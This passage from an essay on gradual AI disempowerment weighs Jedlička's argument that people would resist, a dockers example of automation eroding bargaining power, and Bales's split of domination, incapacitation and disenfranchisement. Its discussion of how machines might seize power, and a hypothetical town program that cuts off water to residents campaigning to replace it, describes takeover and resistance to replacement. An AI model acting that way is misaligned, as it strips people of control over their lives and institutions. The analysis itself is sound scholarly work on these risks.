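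His remaining objection is that people would have time to respond to a gradual loss of power. They could study it as it happened and resist it with better tools than they have today, including AI, whereas a sudden seizure of power would leave them no chance to respond.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses Wiener's language of feedback to criticise accounts such as that of Kulveit and colleagues. He says they contain only positive feedback, in which society slides toward disaster and nobody organises against it. He argues that history is full of negative feedback, in which people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change the course of events. He borrows an image from Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through. He also thinks the greatest disruption might come from people's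 expectation of powerful AI, before the machines arrive, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank when its customers all withdraw their money.

Jedlička is right that an account without opposition is incomplete, but his criticism does not show that the opposition would win, and automation may weaken it. Suppose that 1,000 dockers unload every ship in a port. If they strike, the port closes, so its owners must negotiate. Once machines unload nine ships in ten, a strike by the remaining 100 dockers delays only a tenth of the trade. The dockers have less bargaining power, even though they have more to complain about. Much of the negative feedback in the history of industry worked through people's ability to stop work, which automation takes away. Votes, lawsuits and riots depend less directly on that ability.

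If this is right, opposition is most effective early. Only about a fifth of American firms use AI for anything, so workers and voters have kept most of their influence. Davidson finds the gradual pace reassuring, but it helps only if people act while their refusal still matters.

### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Davidson and Kulveit's team partly disagree because "disempowerment" can mean several things. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three meanings. Domination is illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

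A town might let a program run its services. If the program cuts off the water of residents who campaign to replace it, it dominates them. If it sells the land to data centres until nobody can afford a house, it incapacitates the residents without giving anyone an order. If it keeps them healthy, housed and amused while their votes have no effect on what the town becomes, it only disenfranchises them. Mumford's bribe would lead to this third outcome.

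Bales uses the distinction to show what is wrong with arguing that people will be disempowered because machines are becoming more capable. Power over others is something one party has at another's expense, so if machines gained illegitimate power over people, people would lose by definition. But the usual reason for expecting machines to seek power is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. These give power to do things, which one party can gain without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes richer, and her patients can also do more than before. Anyone who makes this argument therefore has to explain how greater capability would lead to disempowerment.

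Machines might disempower people by taking resources they need, or by controlling them to use their labour or stop them interfering. Bales points out that controlling people requires machines in a middle range of ability. Weak machines could not do it, and very strong ones might neither need human labour nor be threatened by human resistance. Even in the middle range, trade might serve a machine better than force, as it often does between countries. The future of civilisation also has little bearing on a machine's goal if that goal is small and short-term. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting it is speculative.

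Bales writes about machines that actively seize power and sets the gradual route aside. He notes that many systems with narrow goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people even if none of them aimed to, but says that modelling this would need a separate paper. Kulveit and colleagues in effect describe that case. Their route does not require Bales's middle range of ability, because the machines don't have to overpower anyone.

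Practical dominance overlaps with all three of his forms but is distinct from each. People whose lives depend on a system they cannot correct may be comfortable for as long as it happens to serve them well. Some philosophers would already call this domination, because a slave with a kind master is still a slave, but the comparison fits poorly when the system has no will. The gradual route threatens disenfranchisement most directly, since people could lose their influence over institutions long before they went hungry. It leads to incapacitation if they also lose their incomes and nobody replaces that income. If Davidson is right about property, the people at the bottom would face domination in the old sense, by other people.
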